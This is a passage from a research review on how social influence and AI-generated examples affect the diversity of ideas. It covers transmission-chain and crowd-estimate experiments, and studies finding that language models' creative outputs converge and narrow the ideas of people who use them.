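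Three of the other chains settled on the falling line, including one that had started from random pairs, and one never settled. The falling line also appeared for at least one generation in eleven chains. People evidently expect a rising line strongly and a falling line less strongly, so a chain sometimes stays with the falling line for a while. This fits Griffiths and Kalish's theorem that chains end up spread across possible rules in proportion to people's expectations.

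The planted U-shaped curves vanished faster than MacNeil and Sherif's 12-inch norm. Each student learned from only one predecessor, so there were no older members to correct newcomers. The bars also gave students less guidance than a group's repeated agreement would. The experiment implies that an unusual starting idea can disappear within a handful of people. The chains also became similar without a common source, as the theory of iterated learning predicts when people share the same expectations.

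### The same start, different endings

Salganik, Dodds and Watts found the reverse when people chose among songs. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) describes a website where 14,341 visitors could listen to, rate and download 48 unknown songs by unknown bands. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others entered one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, and visitors could not see the counts from other worlds.

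Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its downloads among visitors who saw no counts. They also measured inequality, which is how unevenly the downloads in one world are shared among the songs, and unpredictability, which is how much a song's share differs from one world to another. Both were higher when visitors could see the counts, with all eight worlds more unequal than the market without counts. Both rose further in a second experiment, in which the website listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

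Influence thus reduced variety within each world and increased the differences between worlds. Someone who saw only one world would have found clear hits and could easily have attributed their success to quality afterwards. Two differences probably explain why the music market and the chains of bars gave opposite results. Download counts accumulate, so the earliest visitors' choices stayed visible, while each student in the bar experiment saw only the latest answers. People also shared a strong expectation about the bars, but their tastes in unknown songs were only moderately similar.

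The visitors could choose songs but not change them, so the experiment concerns how people select ideas, not how they invent them. It most resembles a website where readers vote on other people's suggestions. If several sites each run their own vote, each may end up with a narrow set of favourites, but together they can keep more variety than one large site would, as long as the sites stay separate.

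### Estimates that converge without improving

Taste has no correct answer, so the music market can't show whether influence leads groups towards better answers. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, used factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had in 2006. In sessions of twelve, 144 students in Zurich sat in separate cubicles and answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw the average of the twelve answers, all twelve answers, or nothing new. They earned money for accurate answers but not for agreeing with each other.

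The average guess of a crowd can be accurate because people's errors partly cancel out, but this depends on the kind of average. When Lorenz and colleagues asked students to estimate a number of murders, the correct answer was 198, but a few very high guesses raised the ordinary mean to 838. The geometric mean, which is less affected by very high guesses, was 174. Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean to measure the group's error, but they showed students the ordinary mean between rounds.

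Students who saw other people's answers moved much closer together over the five rounds. The group's average became slightly more accurate, particularly when students saw the mean, but the improvement was not significant. In some cases the answers clustered around a wrong value, with the truth near the edge of their range or outside it. The students also became more confident.

In a reply to the paper, Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected that each student's own estimates had improved. Rauhut (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, and the other authors agreed, but argued that this was to be expected from an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

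average individual error = error of the group's average + diversity

Errors here are squared distances from the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance from the group's mean. Suppose the truth is 50 and three people guess 30, 60 and 90. Their mean is 60, so the group's error is 100. The individual errors are 400, 100 and 1,600, which average 700, and the diversity is 600. After talking, they guess 55, 60 and 65. The average individual error drops to about 117, but the mean is still 60, so the group's error is still 100. The range of guesses also no longer includes the truth. Because the guesses are now closer together, someone who consulted all three would be more confident in the mean, even though it is no more accurate.

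Both sides are right, one about the individual and the other about the group. A student who wanted to win money was better off seeing the others' answers. An official who wanted twelve independent expert opinions would have got less information if the experts had seen one another's answers. The umbrella uses showed the same difference between one person's result and the group's.

Later researchers found that the effect of social influence on accuracy depends on the first guesses. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduces the Zurich results with a model of interacting individuals and argues that influence can't be called good or bad for crowds in general, because its effect depends on how varied and how accurate the first guesses are. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022)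 reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect depends on how the spread of the first guesses interacts with how far a few people dominate the flow of information.

A group may not converge on one answer. Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013), in *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, recorded how 59 people revised their answers to 15 factual questions after seeing another person's answer and how confident that person was. In a model built from these revisions, repeated exchanges could lead a group to agree or split it into camps with different opinions.

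It also matters whether people answer before seeing others' answers. The Zurich students did, and Deutsch and Gerard had found decades earlier that students who wrote down their own judgement first were much harder to sway. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* concerns people who answer one after another, as in a chain, so an early mistake can spread before later people have thought for themselves. When these people could see how many had already chosen each answer, individual answers became more accurate, but the majority was wrong more often.

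### Chains that make something new

Apart from those choosing songs, these participants had to remember, estimate or learn a rule, so they had good reason to stay close to what they were shown, which was the best evidence available. But somebody inventing a use for a tyre has a reason to move away from the examples they see. The lifetimes measured with lights and bars therefore don't apply directly to ideas, and probably overstate how long one specific idea survives. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, a recent comparison of writing chains by Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), people were more likely than AI systems to remove or substantially change the story elements they received.

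The drift towards whatever comes easily to people is more likely to carry over to invention, because it depends on what each newcomer brings to the task. An instruction to be creative may weaken this drift by making people reject their first idea. The finding that individuals can gain while the group loses variety also applies to invention, although ideas have no true value to measure a group's error against.

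When people can see whether a new design works, building on others often raises quality. Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen asked groups of four to build paper aeroplanes or towers of spaghetti and modelling clay, replacing members one at a time. Later generations' planes flew significantly further and their towers were significantly taller. Mesoudi and Whiten caution that one person practising for the same total time might have done as well, and the experiment did not test this.

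In a later tower experiment, builders in some chains could not easily judge whether a new design would score well, because the experimenters waited five minutes and tested each tower's stability before measuring its height. In these chains, designs became easier to recognise as the work of one chain, and height barely improved from one generation to the next. When the experimenters measured at once, towers grew steadily taller. People therefore seem to copy more when trying something new is risky, which makes designs more alike within each chain while keeping the chains different from one another.

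The number of people whose work each newcomer sees also matters. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes an experiment by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues in which newcomers to difficult tasks, such as tying complex knots, improved much more over time if they could learn from five people in the previous generation instead of only one. But Youngblood and colleagues report that when everyone in a network is connected to everyone else, people soon settle on the same solution. That works for easy problems, but people in partly connected networks keep enough variety in their solutions to reach complex innovations that people in fully connected networks never find.

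Tasks with no physical test show the trade-off more clearly. In 2010, Greg Little and three colleagues paid online workers to describe images, invent company names and decipher blurred text. Some worked separately, in parallel, and others saw and built on earlier workers' answers. Building on earlier answers raised the average quality in all three tasks, though the gain was statistically significant only for descriptions and names. But the names and transcriptions from separate workers varied more, which matters when only the best answer will be used. A poor early guess at the blurred text could also mislead later workers, a case of fixation passed from person to person.

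A set of ideas can have a higher average but a worse best idea, because the best of many depends heavily on the spread. If ratings follow a normal distribution, the best of 30 names lies on average about two standard deviations above the mean. In an invented example, names from separate workers average 6.0 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 1.0, and names from a chain, where workers saw earlier names, average 6.3 with a standard deviation of 0.7. The best of 30 should then score about 8.0 for the separate workers and 7.7 for the chain. A company that could choose among the names would do better with separate workers, while one that had to use whichever name came next would do better with the chain. The chain also has the advantage for image descriptions, where every sentence can add something and the spread isn't needed.

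Lixiu Yu and Jeffrey Nickerson (2011) ran an experiment in which 1,047 people took part in sketching, combining and judging chairs for children. One crowd drew the original chairs, and each of the next two crowds combined the previous crowd's chairs into new ones. Other participants judged the third crowd's chairs to be more creative than the first crowd's. When combining chairs, people kept some features, altered others and added new ones.

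The third-generation chairs were rated higher, but the ratings do not measure how varied the chairs were as a set. If each chair combines two earlier ones, a third-generation chair can have up to four ancestors among the originals, and chairs with ancestors in common are likely to share features. How much the set narrows depends partly on how organisers choose the pairs. If they use only the best-rated chairs as parents, each round discards the features found only in the others. Letting every chair become a parent keeps more of the original features, though the average rating may rise more slowly.

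Moving people between groups does not necessarily restore variety either. In 1955, Edward Rose and William Felton had small groups discuss what they saw in ink blots, and moved members between some of the groups. Groups with fixed membership produced significantly more new interpretations than groups whose members kept moving. Mesoudi and Whiten suggest that newcomers could repeat what they had said in their previous group, while people who stayed together had to think of something else. They add that the result might differ for ideas that can work well or badly, such as ways to build a tower, because a newcomer may bring a better method.

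## Tests of AI models: how alike their ideas are

Someone who moves between groups may repeat the same ideas in each one. An AI model does this on a much larger scale, because the same system answers everyone who uses it. How much it narrows a population's ideas depends on how varied one model's answers are and whether different models give different ideas.

### Models from different companies

Wenger and Kenett (2026), in *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, gave the same creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people recruited online. Their preprint, *We're Different, We're the Same*, describes three tests. The alternate uses task covered five objects. In Forward Flow, people start from a word such as "candle" and keep adding the next word that comes to mind, up to 20 words. The Divergent Association Task asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible. For the main comparison,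 they kept only seven models, each from a different company, so that near-copies of one model would not inflate the similarity.

The table gives the preprint's averages. Originality is how far an answer is from its prompt or, in the word tests, how far apart a respondent's words are from each other. Spread is the cosine distance between two respondents' answers. The effect size is the difference between people and models, measured in standard deviations, and 0.8 or more counts as large.

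| Test | Originality, people | Originality, models | Effect size | Spread, people | Spread, models | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate uses | 0.696 | 0.711 | 0.1 | 0.738 | 0.459 | 2.2 |
| Forward Flow | 0.637 | 0.603 | 0.5 | 0.835 | 0.534 | 2.0 |
| Divergent Association | 0.753 | 0.801 | 0.8 | 0.819 | 0.665 | 1.4 |

Single answers from models were about as original as people's, a little more original on two tests and a little less on Forward Flow. But on all three tests, two models' answers were much more alike than two people's. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the Divergent Association Task in which "ocean" appeared in more than 90 per cent of the models' lists.

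Part of the gap in the alternate uses task comes from wording. When Wenger and Kenett compared only one-word uses, the effect size fell from 2.2 to 1.1. Length can't explain the gap on the other two tests, which fix the number of words. The result is also based on only seven models, which form 21 pairs, all from 2024 or earlier.

Using models from different companies added almost no variety. Five Llama models, all from Meta, had an average spread of 0.441, compared with 0.445 for the unrelated models, but the comparison was too small to detect a modest difference.

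Patel, Wenger and colleagues extended the test to 68 models that 12 companies released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model listed uses for ten objects and answered 100 open-ended requests from real chats. The researchers compared each model only with models that other companies released at about the same time. The average distance between lists of uses fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest, while for the chat requests it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The trend was downward in all 1,000 reruns, which used different models to represent each company. But the researchers did not keep the length of the answers constant. If newer models write longer answers, embeddings would make those answers look more alike, as Liu and Shu found with Reddit comments.

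Any such measurement needs a sensible baseline, because two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In 2025, Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models 50 times each for a metaphor involving time. They reported that the answers fell into two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver, and called the effect an "Artificial Hivemind". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and used a language model to label what each answer compared time to. Some of the 750 answers offered several metaphors: 80.5 per cent compared time to a river, 18.4 per cent to a sculptor, 16.4 per cent to a pickpocket and 13.6 per cent to a weaver. Among the 617 answers with a single metaphor, 85.1 per cent compared time to a river. The two-cluster description was therefore wrong,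 but the answers were at least as concentrated as it implied.

Jiang and colleagues treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, and compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and found that 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs also exceeded 0.8. Jiang's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after the correction. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Wenger and Kenett's design is less open to this objection because people answered the same prompts as the models.

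### Pools of ideas from people and from AI

A company that collects ideas cares about how good the best one is as well as how varied the ideas are. For *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues took 200 product ideas that MBA students wrote in 2021, all for items that college students could buy for $50 or less. They had GPT-4 write another 200, half of them after seeing six good ideas from earlier classes. College-age raters gave the students' ideas an average purchase probability of 40.4 per cent, compared with 46.4 per cent for GPT-4's ideas without examples and 49.3 per cent with them. Of the 40 best-rated ideas, 35 came from GPT-4.

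GPT-4's ideas were also much more alike. Their average cosine similarity was 0.414 without examples and 0.428 with them, compared with 0.221 for the students' ideas. When Terwiesch and colleagues had a language model rephrase all 400 ideas, 80 to 90 per cent of the gap remained. But the ratings of GPT-4's ideas varied about as much as those of the students' ideas. Similar products can differ a good deal in how much people want them, so GPT-4's narrower pool could still contain most of the top-rated ideas.

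Terwiesch and colleagues added data from three earlier studies, one of which supplied two datasets. The table shows the average similarity within each pool, with a range for studies that tried several prompts.

| Task | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Products for college students | 0.221 | 0.414–0.428 |
| Unmet needs in a circular economy | 0.254 | 0.448–0.642 |
| Solutions to those needs | 0.382 | 0.559–0.678 |
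| Consequences of an imagined event | 0.112 | 0.270 |
| Alternate uses | 0.172 | 0.190 |

The AI pool was less diverse in every comparison, and the result held for two other measures of spread. A model fitted to all five datasets gave a difference in similarity of 0.090 (95 per cent interval 0.038 to 0.142). That estimate is smaller than four of the five differences measured separately, so the direction of the difference is better established than its size. All the AI ideas in the five datasets came from GPT-3 or GPT-4.

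### Whether the ideas that models miss are good

A narrower pool of ideas would do no harm if it left out only bad ones. Moon and colleagues tested this with 8,685 college admissions essays written before ChatGPT, uses for a brick and a knife, and advice to a student whose roommate steals food from the pizzeria where they both work. They scored how far each person's answer lay outside or between the clusters formed by 120 answers that GPT-5-mini gave to the same prompt. They then checked whether people with high scores did worse on nine outcomes.

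People whose answers were further from the AI's did better on five of the nine measures. The standardised slopes included .33 for the essays' creativity, .20 for the originality of the advice as rated by people, .10 for the applicants' SAT scores and .05 for their later college grades. The other four slopes were close to zero. None of the nine was likely to be below −.10, the smallest harm that Moon and colleagues had decided in advance to count.

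The researchers repeated the brick test against 66 models from Patel and colleagues' collection, each of which supplied ten uses. People's answers still varied more than the models' did. Raters also tended to judge people's answers as more original the further they were from the models' answers (.17). When the comparison was with GPT-5-mini alone, distance had almost no link with the originality of people's uses for the brick and knife (.03).

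Raters tend to reward unusual answers for originality, so a link between originality and distance from common AI answers is unsurprising. The quality and effectiveness of the advice are a stricter test. Their slopes against that distance were .02 and .04, so unusual advice was about as good as ordinary advice. The essays came only from applicants who were admitted and enrolled, and SAT scores describe the writer more than the idea.

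Terwiesch and colleagues found the opposite with the students' products. Purchase intent fell by about 3 percentage points for each 0.1 of cosine distance between an idea and the nearest GPT-4 idea. Shoppers may prefer familiar kinds of product, whereas nothing in the advice task favours the familiar. But when they split the 400 ideas at the median for both novelty and purchase intent, the students and GPT-4 had equal numbers of ideas in the top half on both. Models therefore miss some ideas that are both new and wanted, although people are less likely to want the average product they miss.

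### Why models give similar answers

Much of the similarity probably comes from the training text. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) notes that many leading models may learn from the same large collections of web pages, such as those based on Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Deng and colleagues add that a model blends what millions of people have written, while each person knows only a small, peculiar part of it. A birdwatcher asked for a fitness product might think of a hiking app that follows migration routes, but every new session with a model starts from the same blend.

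If this is right, sessions should resemble each other from their first idea. Deng and colleagues took first ideas in groups of ten and counted the categories of context, need and product form that each group covered. Ten people covered 14.3 categories on average, ten sessions of GPT-4o covered 8.7, and ten sessions of the newer gpt-5.6-sol covered 4.2. The lowest possible score is 3, when all ten ideas fall in the same categories.

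In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Instruction tuning then trains it on sample requests and answers, and later stages reward answers that people prefer or that are correct. Many researchers have blamed these later stages for the lack of variety in models' answers. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested four open models after each stage, asking each of 100 open-ended questions 50 times. After instruction tuning alone, the average similarity between a model's answers was already above 0.7 for most questions. The later stages raised it only modestly.

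Fortier and colleagues then tuned a Llama model themselves, using 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five test topics, which included time and nostalgia. The tuned model still favoured one comparison for four of the five topics. Next they added a single metaphor for each topic. When it used the model's most common comparison, that comparison's share of the answers rose to between 48 and 92 per cent. When it used the sixth most common, the share was between 1 and 12 per cent. One example of a deliberately odd metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, was not enough to make the model use it, though five to seven copies were enough for time. They conclude that tuning mostly amplifies habits from pretraining.

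Their tests of untuned models complicate this conclusion. Given a plain sentence to complete, the models compared time to anything from a rubber band to a worm. When the researchers added a chatbot's cheerful greeting before the same sentence, Llama chose a river 87 per cent of the time, and two other models chose a thief 85 and 76 per cent of the time. The models could still produce a wide range of comparisons after pretraining, but the greeting made them favour one. The experiments cover only metaphors on five topics, and commercial tuning uses far more data, so it may have effects that these tests missed.

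More randomness made GPT-4o's product ideas somewhat more diverse, but still less diverse than students' ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues raised the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less probable words, from 0 to 1. Diversity (1 minus the average similarity) rose from 0.618 to 0.679, compared with 0.773 for the students' ideas. At temperatures above 1, the output often stopped making sense.

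### What a different prompt or model achieves

Asking models to be creative makes their ideas a little more varied. When Wenger and Kenett told the models to be imaginative, the spread of their answers in the alternate uses task rose from 0.459 to 0.503. When they also asked for bold answers and promised $200 for the best score, the spread reached 0.576, still well below the 0.738 for people. Telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also raised the spread, to 0.492, so some of the gain may come from changing the standard prompt in any way.

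The choice of model made a bigger difference in the product task. Diversity ranged from 0.495 for o3-mini, which kept proposing desk organisers, to 0.756 for GPT-4 Turbo. Most of the later models scored higher than the March 2023 version of GPT-4 (0.585), but scores did not rise steadily with release date. A pool of ideas drawn equally from four companies' models scored 0.763, and Terwiesch and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between this and the students' 0.773. The pool was only slightly more diverse than GPT-4 Turbo alone, its most varied model.

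That near-tie with people seems to contradict Wenger and Kenett, but Terwiesch and colleagues asked each model for lists of 100 ideas, and filling a list that long takes a model past the obvious ones. Diversity fell sharply when they asked GPT-4o for one idea in each of many separate sessions, which is closer to what happens when many people each ask a chatbot for an idea.

Prompts that give each session a different starting point produce more varied ideas. Deng and colleagues gave each session a random persona, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. Across 99 sessions, these personas produced 208 combinations of categories, the same number that 99 people produced, while personas of famous fitness entrepreneurs produced 164. But a random persona made each session stick more closely to its own theme. To counter this, the researchers had the model draft ten short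 titles, revise them to be bolder and more distinct, and only then write out the ideas.

| Who produced the ideas (83 people or sessions) | Combinations covered |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85 |
| GPT-4o, drafting and revising | 152 |
| People | 196 |
| People, drafting and revising | 184 |
| GPT-4o with random personas, drafting and revising | 240 |

So a model can produce a wider range of ideas than people do when someone sets it up to do so. A person who types a short request won't get that wider range unless the company behind the chatbot builds it in. Drafting and revising did not help people, which fits the older finding that instructions to avoid an example rarely work.

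AI models may also produce more variety in long tasks with many decisions. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two AI agents analyse whether immigration reduces support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already answered with the same data. In 20 runs each, Claude Code fitted an average of 53 statistical models per run and Codex 18, compared with 16 for a sample of 20 human teams. However, much of this variety was within single runs. The agents' plans all called for 14 to 21 models, while the human teams' plans ranged from 4 to 21.

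### Models that rewrite or learn from other models

In a chain made only of models, each model rewrites the previous one's text. The theory of iterated learning predicts that such a chain drifts towards whatever the models produce most readily, and Schaeffer and colleagues' metaphors suggest how narrow that can be. Suppose that each model keeps the metaphor it receives half the time and otherwise writes its own, which is a river in 85 per cent of cases. The starting metaphor soon disappears. In the long run, 85 per cent of chains use the river metaphor, and two independent chains both use it 72 per cent of the time. If the models always choose their most probable answer, every chain ends with the river.

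How quickly a model loses the starting metaphor should depend on the instruction. A model that only corrects spelling will keep it for a long time, while one that writes a fresh version may lose it at once. The all-AI story chains that Youngblood and colleagues describe did converge, as the theory predicts. Asking for novelty at each step may not prevent this. Terwiesch and colleagues had a model make each of 100 product ideas bolder, twice in a row, and the result fell short of their expectations.

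Training new models on the output of old ones repeats the same loop more slowly, once per model instead of once per reader. The effect became known as model collapse through a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. Models trained repeatedly on AI text lose the rare parts of the original data and produce increasingly uniform output. According to Fortier and colleagues, later work found that a model trained on another's output can inherit and amplify its lack of variety, and a 2025 paper offered a proof that collapse follows when real data is finite. Argus Lab's *AI and creativity* (2024) adds that AI text posted online ends up in other companies' training data, which could also make rival models more alike.

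Fresh human writing slows the loss. Suppose, for example, that each model's output has 90 per cent of the variance of its training text. If every model learns only from the previous one, 35 per cent of the original variance remains after ten generations. If half of each model's training text is new human writing, the variance settles at 82 per cent, and if a tenth is, it settles at 47 per cent.

Released models do not yet show a steady collapse in variety, since several later models in Terwiesch and colleagues' test were more varied than the GPT-4 of 2023. The falling distances between companies that Patel and colleagues found could come partly from this loop, but also from other shared training methods. The illustration also assumes that human writing keeps its full variety, but it would lose some if people's own ideas had moved towards the AI's.

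## Experiments in which the examples come from AI

For people's own ideas to drift towards those of AI models, individuals would first have to use AI ideas. Researchers have often tested this first step since ChatGPT appeared, usually by comparing what people produce with and without access to an AI system. Participants in these experiments don't see each other's work. Li and colleagues note that in most of this research the person remains responsible for the task while the AI supplies suggestions. Few of the experiments therefore involve passive exposure. People ask for the AI's ideas and can copy them word for word, which was harder for the students who saw drawings of creatures for 90 seconds.

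### Story openings from GPT-4

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Ninety-five worked unaided, 100 could request one three-sentence opening idea from GPT-4, and 98 could request up to five. Most did (82 of the 100 and 93 of the 98), and those allowed up to five requested 2.55 on average. A separate group of 600 people then rated six stories each without knowing that some writers had access to AI.

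Access to one idea raised ratings of novelty by 5.4 per cent, and access to five raised them by 8.1 per cent. Usefulness, which here meant how well a story suited its readers and how likely it was to become a publishable book, rose by 3.7 per cent with one idea and 9.0 per cent with five. Raters also found the stories from the five-idea group more enjoyable, better written and less boring, but no funnier. The writers' ratings of their own stories did not differ reliably between the groups.

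AI ideas helped the less creative writers, as measured by the Divergent Association Task, which everyone took before writing. High scorers received good ratings with or without AI. For low scorers, access to five AI ideas raised novelty by 10.7 per cent and usefulness by 11.5 per cent, which brought them level with the high scorers.

Doshi and Hauser measured variety by comparing each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Similarity rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and by 0.72 points with up to five. The unaided stories' scores spanned 8.1 points, so each increase is about a tenth of that range. Liu and Shu rechecked the data and found that story length does not fully explain the increase.

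The stories had also moved towards the AI's ideas. Stories written without AI help had an average similarity of 82.85 to a randomly picked AI idea on the same topic. When writers could request one AI idea, their stories scored 4.29 points higher in similarity to their AI idea. A perfect copy would score 100, so these writers closed about 0.25 of the gap, or nearer 0.3 if only those who requested an idea were affected. That is similar to the weights of 0.1 to 0.3 from the creature drawings, although a similarity score and a count of tails measure very different things.

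Doshi and Hauser compare the outcome to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using AI while the whole collection becomes narrower. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, they and their colleagues report the same pattern in later experiments, which included writing captions and telling stories together.

Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, ran an experiment with 360 students in Venice using a newer model, which they call ChatGPT-4.2. The students wrote about 150 words on what they would create if they could create things with their thoughts alone, and four raters scored each text from 1 to 10. Access to the AI raised scores only among students who used it, and scores peaked at about eight queries. Students' results on the Divergent Association Task were related to their ratings when they worked alone but not when they had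 AI, which matches the levelling in the story experiment.

Asking the AI for an idea helped almost entirely because students who asked also used more of its wording in their texts. Raters may therefore have rewarded the writing more than the idea, much as automated scorers reward wordy answers. Students chose how often to query the AI, so the peak at eight queries may partly reflect the kind of student who asks that often.

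### The same toy from many people

Repetition can be much worse when people submit short ideas than when they write stories, which can develop in many directions from one opening. In experiments published in 2024, Lee and Chung asked people for gift ideas, toys made from everyday objects and new uses for household items. Participants worked with ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5), with a web search or with neither, and each submitted one idea. Raters judged the ideas from ChatGPT users more creative, by 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reproduced these results from the original data and code in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*.

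In 2025, Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalysed the same ideas for variety in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*. In 37 of 45 comparisons across five experiments, ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less diverse. When the task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, 94 per cent of the ideas from ChatGPT users overlapped with one another, according to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". All the ideas from people without AI were unique.

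The nine people who arrived at the same name probably typed similar requests, received similar answers and submitted them with few changes. A slight influence from an example is unlikely to explain the match. In the copying model, their behavior corresponds to a weight close to 1, far above the weight of about a quarter in the story experiment. The size of the pool and the way the ideas were sorted could not plausibly account for a gap this wide.

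Models newer than GPT-3.5 are not necessarily less repetitive, as Deng and colleagues found when they compared gpt-5.6-sol with GPT-4o. Anyone who submits such a model's first answer would run into the same problem. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, point out that the cues that bring ideas to mind normally come from people's own surroundings and company, whereas a model can give millions of people the same cues.

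People who use AI in this way may not notice any narrowing. In 2024, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski compared ChatGPT with a creativity tool that used no AI, and the loss of variety that *Technohybridism* (2026) reports appeared only between people. Different ChatGPT users' ideas were more alike, but their individual lists were no less varied.

AI can improve a person's list of ideas without stimulating their own thinking. *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* (2025) describes an experiment in which 75 people brainstormed, some with the option of requesting ideas from a language model. When the researchers counted the model's suggestions, people with the model did better than people working alone on the number, range, novelty and value of ideas. When they counted only people's own ideas, those with the model did no better and may have produced fewer. *Partnering with Generative AI*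 (2025) likewise reports that a model's suggestions did not improve the quality of people's ideas, although its questions did.

### Image generators

Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, added an image generator to the classic fixation experiment. They gave 60 people with some experience of visual design 20 minutes to sketch avatars for a kind and caring chatbot. All saw the same example avatar, which had 14 distinctive features. Twenty worked with no further help, twenty could search Google Images, and twenty could use Midjourney V4, the default version in May 2023.

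Both tools kept people closer to the example. A typical sketch contained an estimated 24 per cent of the example's features when people had no help, 33 per cent with Google Images and 35 per cent with Midjourney. The difference between the two tools is much smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate.

Participants with either tool also tended to draw fewer sketches, and fewer kinds of sketch, partly because searching and writing prompts took time. Google Images reduced the number of sketches more clearly than Midjourney did. Midjourney slightly reduced originality, measured as the share of other participants who had no sketch of the same kind, from about 86 per cent for people without help to about 83 per cent.

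Interviews and logs suggested that people became fixated at two points, when they wrote their prompts and when they sketched from the results. Some stopped copying the example and copied Midjourney's pictures instead, a shift Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call fixation displacement. Counting the example's 14 features misses this copying, so the scores may understate how closely Midjourney users followed images they had seen.

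*The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) contrasts this result with a 2025 experiment in which generative AI improved creative performance during idea generation, an improvement linked to reduced fixation in video recordings. The paper suggests that AI can reduce a person's fixation by offering unfamiliar options, but that an early, complete and polished example can become a strong anchor. This suggestion fits the older finding that the kind of example matters, but nobody has shown that it explains why these two experiments disagree.

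### Receiving ideas or refining one's own

When people ask a chatbot for an idea, they get the idea and its wording together. Dong and Yakura (2026) separated the two in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*. In March 2026 they recruited 644 people, about half of them native English speakers and the rest native speakers of 34 other languages. Each person wrote four metaphors in English, about a boring class, disgusting food or drink, a terrible film or TV show, and a messy room. Every answer had the form "It feels like…", followed by a short explanation.

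One group worked without AI. A second began with five metaphors and explanations from GPT-4o, which they could adopt, adapt or ignore. A third wrote their own metaphor first and then received five suggested explanations for it. The table shows the average similarity between each metaphor and the centre of the other metaphors on the same topic in the same condition, so lower numbers mean more variety.

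| Condition | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI supplies ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI explains the writer's own idea | 0.426 | 0.409 |

People who received AI ideas wrote metaphors that were clearly more alike than those of people without AI, while people who wrote their own first produced almost as much variety as people without AI. So the loss of variety came from being given ideas, at least in this short task.

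Without AI, non-native speakers wrote more varied metaphors than native speakers. This advantage almost disappeared when AI supplied ideas, and Dong and Yakura describe it as undetectable in that case. But the change in the advantage was not statistically significant, so the evidence that AI ideas remove it is weaker than the evidence that they make everyone's ideas more alike.

The third group did lose variety in wording. When Dong and Yakura embedded each metaphor together with its explanation, the answers in both AI conditions were more alike than the unaided ones, and the two conditions did not differ reliably from each other. Other writing experiments also show convergence in style. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) reports that Americans and Japanese, each writing in their own language, moved towards the style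 of an AI draft when they edited it, and moved further when the draft clashed with the usual style of their culture. Averaging predicts this, because the same weight on an example produces a larger shift when the example is further from the writer's starting point.

As in the story experiment, the kind of help that narrowed the pool also benefited individual writers most. Dong and Yakura had 351 people rate the metaphors on scales from 0 to 100 without knowing how the writers had worked. AI ideas raised ratings of aptness and explanation by 3 to 4 points in both language groups. They raised ratings of novelty and surprise by 4.8 points for native speakers but did not reliably raise them for non-native speakers. Help with explanations alone raised ratings by about 3 points for native speakers but did not reliably raise them for non-native speakers. A writer who wanted high ratings would therefore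 do best to ask for ideas, especially if they were a non-native speaker.

The improvement was largest among the weakest metaphors. For native speakers, AI ideas raised novelty and surprise by 7.5 points at the bottom tenth of the ratings and by 4.5 points at the top tenth. For non-native speakers, only about the lowest fifth improved. Dong and Yakura conclude that AI ideas improve the weakest work but not the best. That fits the results for non-native speakers, but native speakers' best metaphors also improved. An organisation that wants only the best idea would have to weigh that improvement against the loss of variety.

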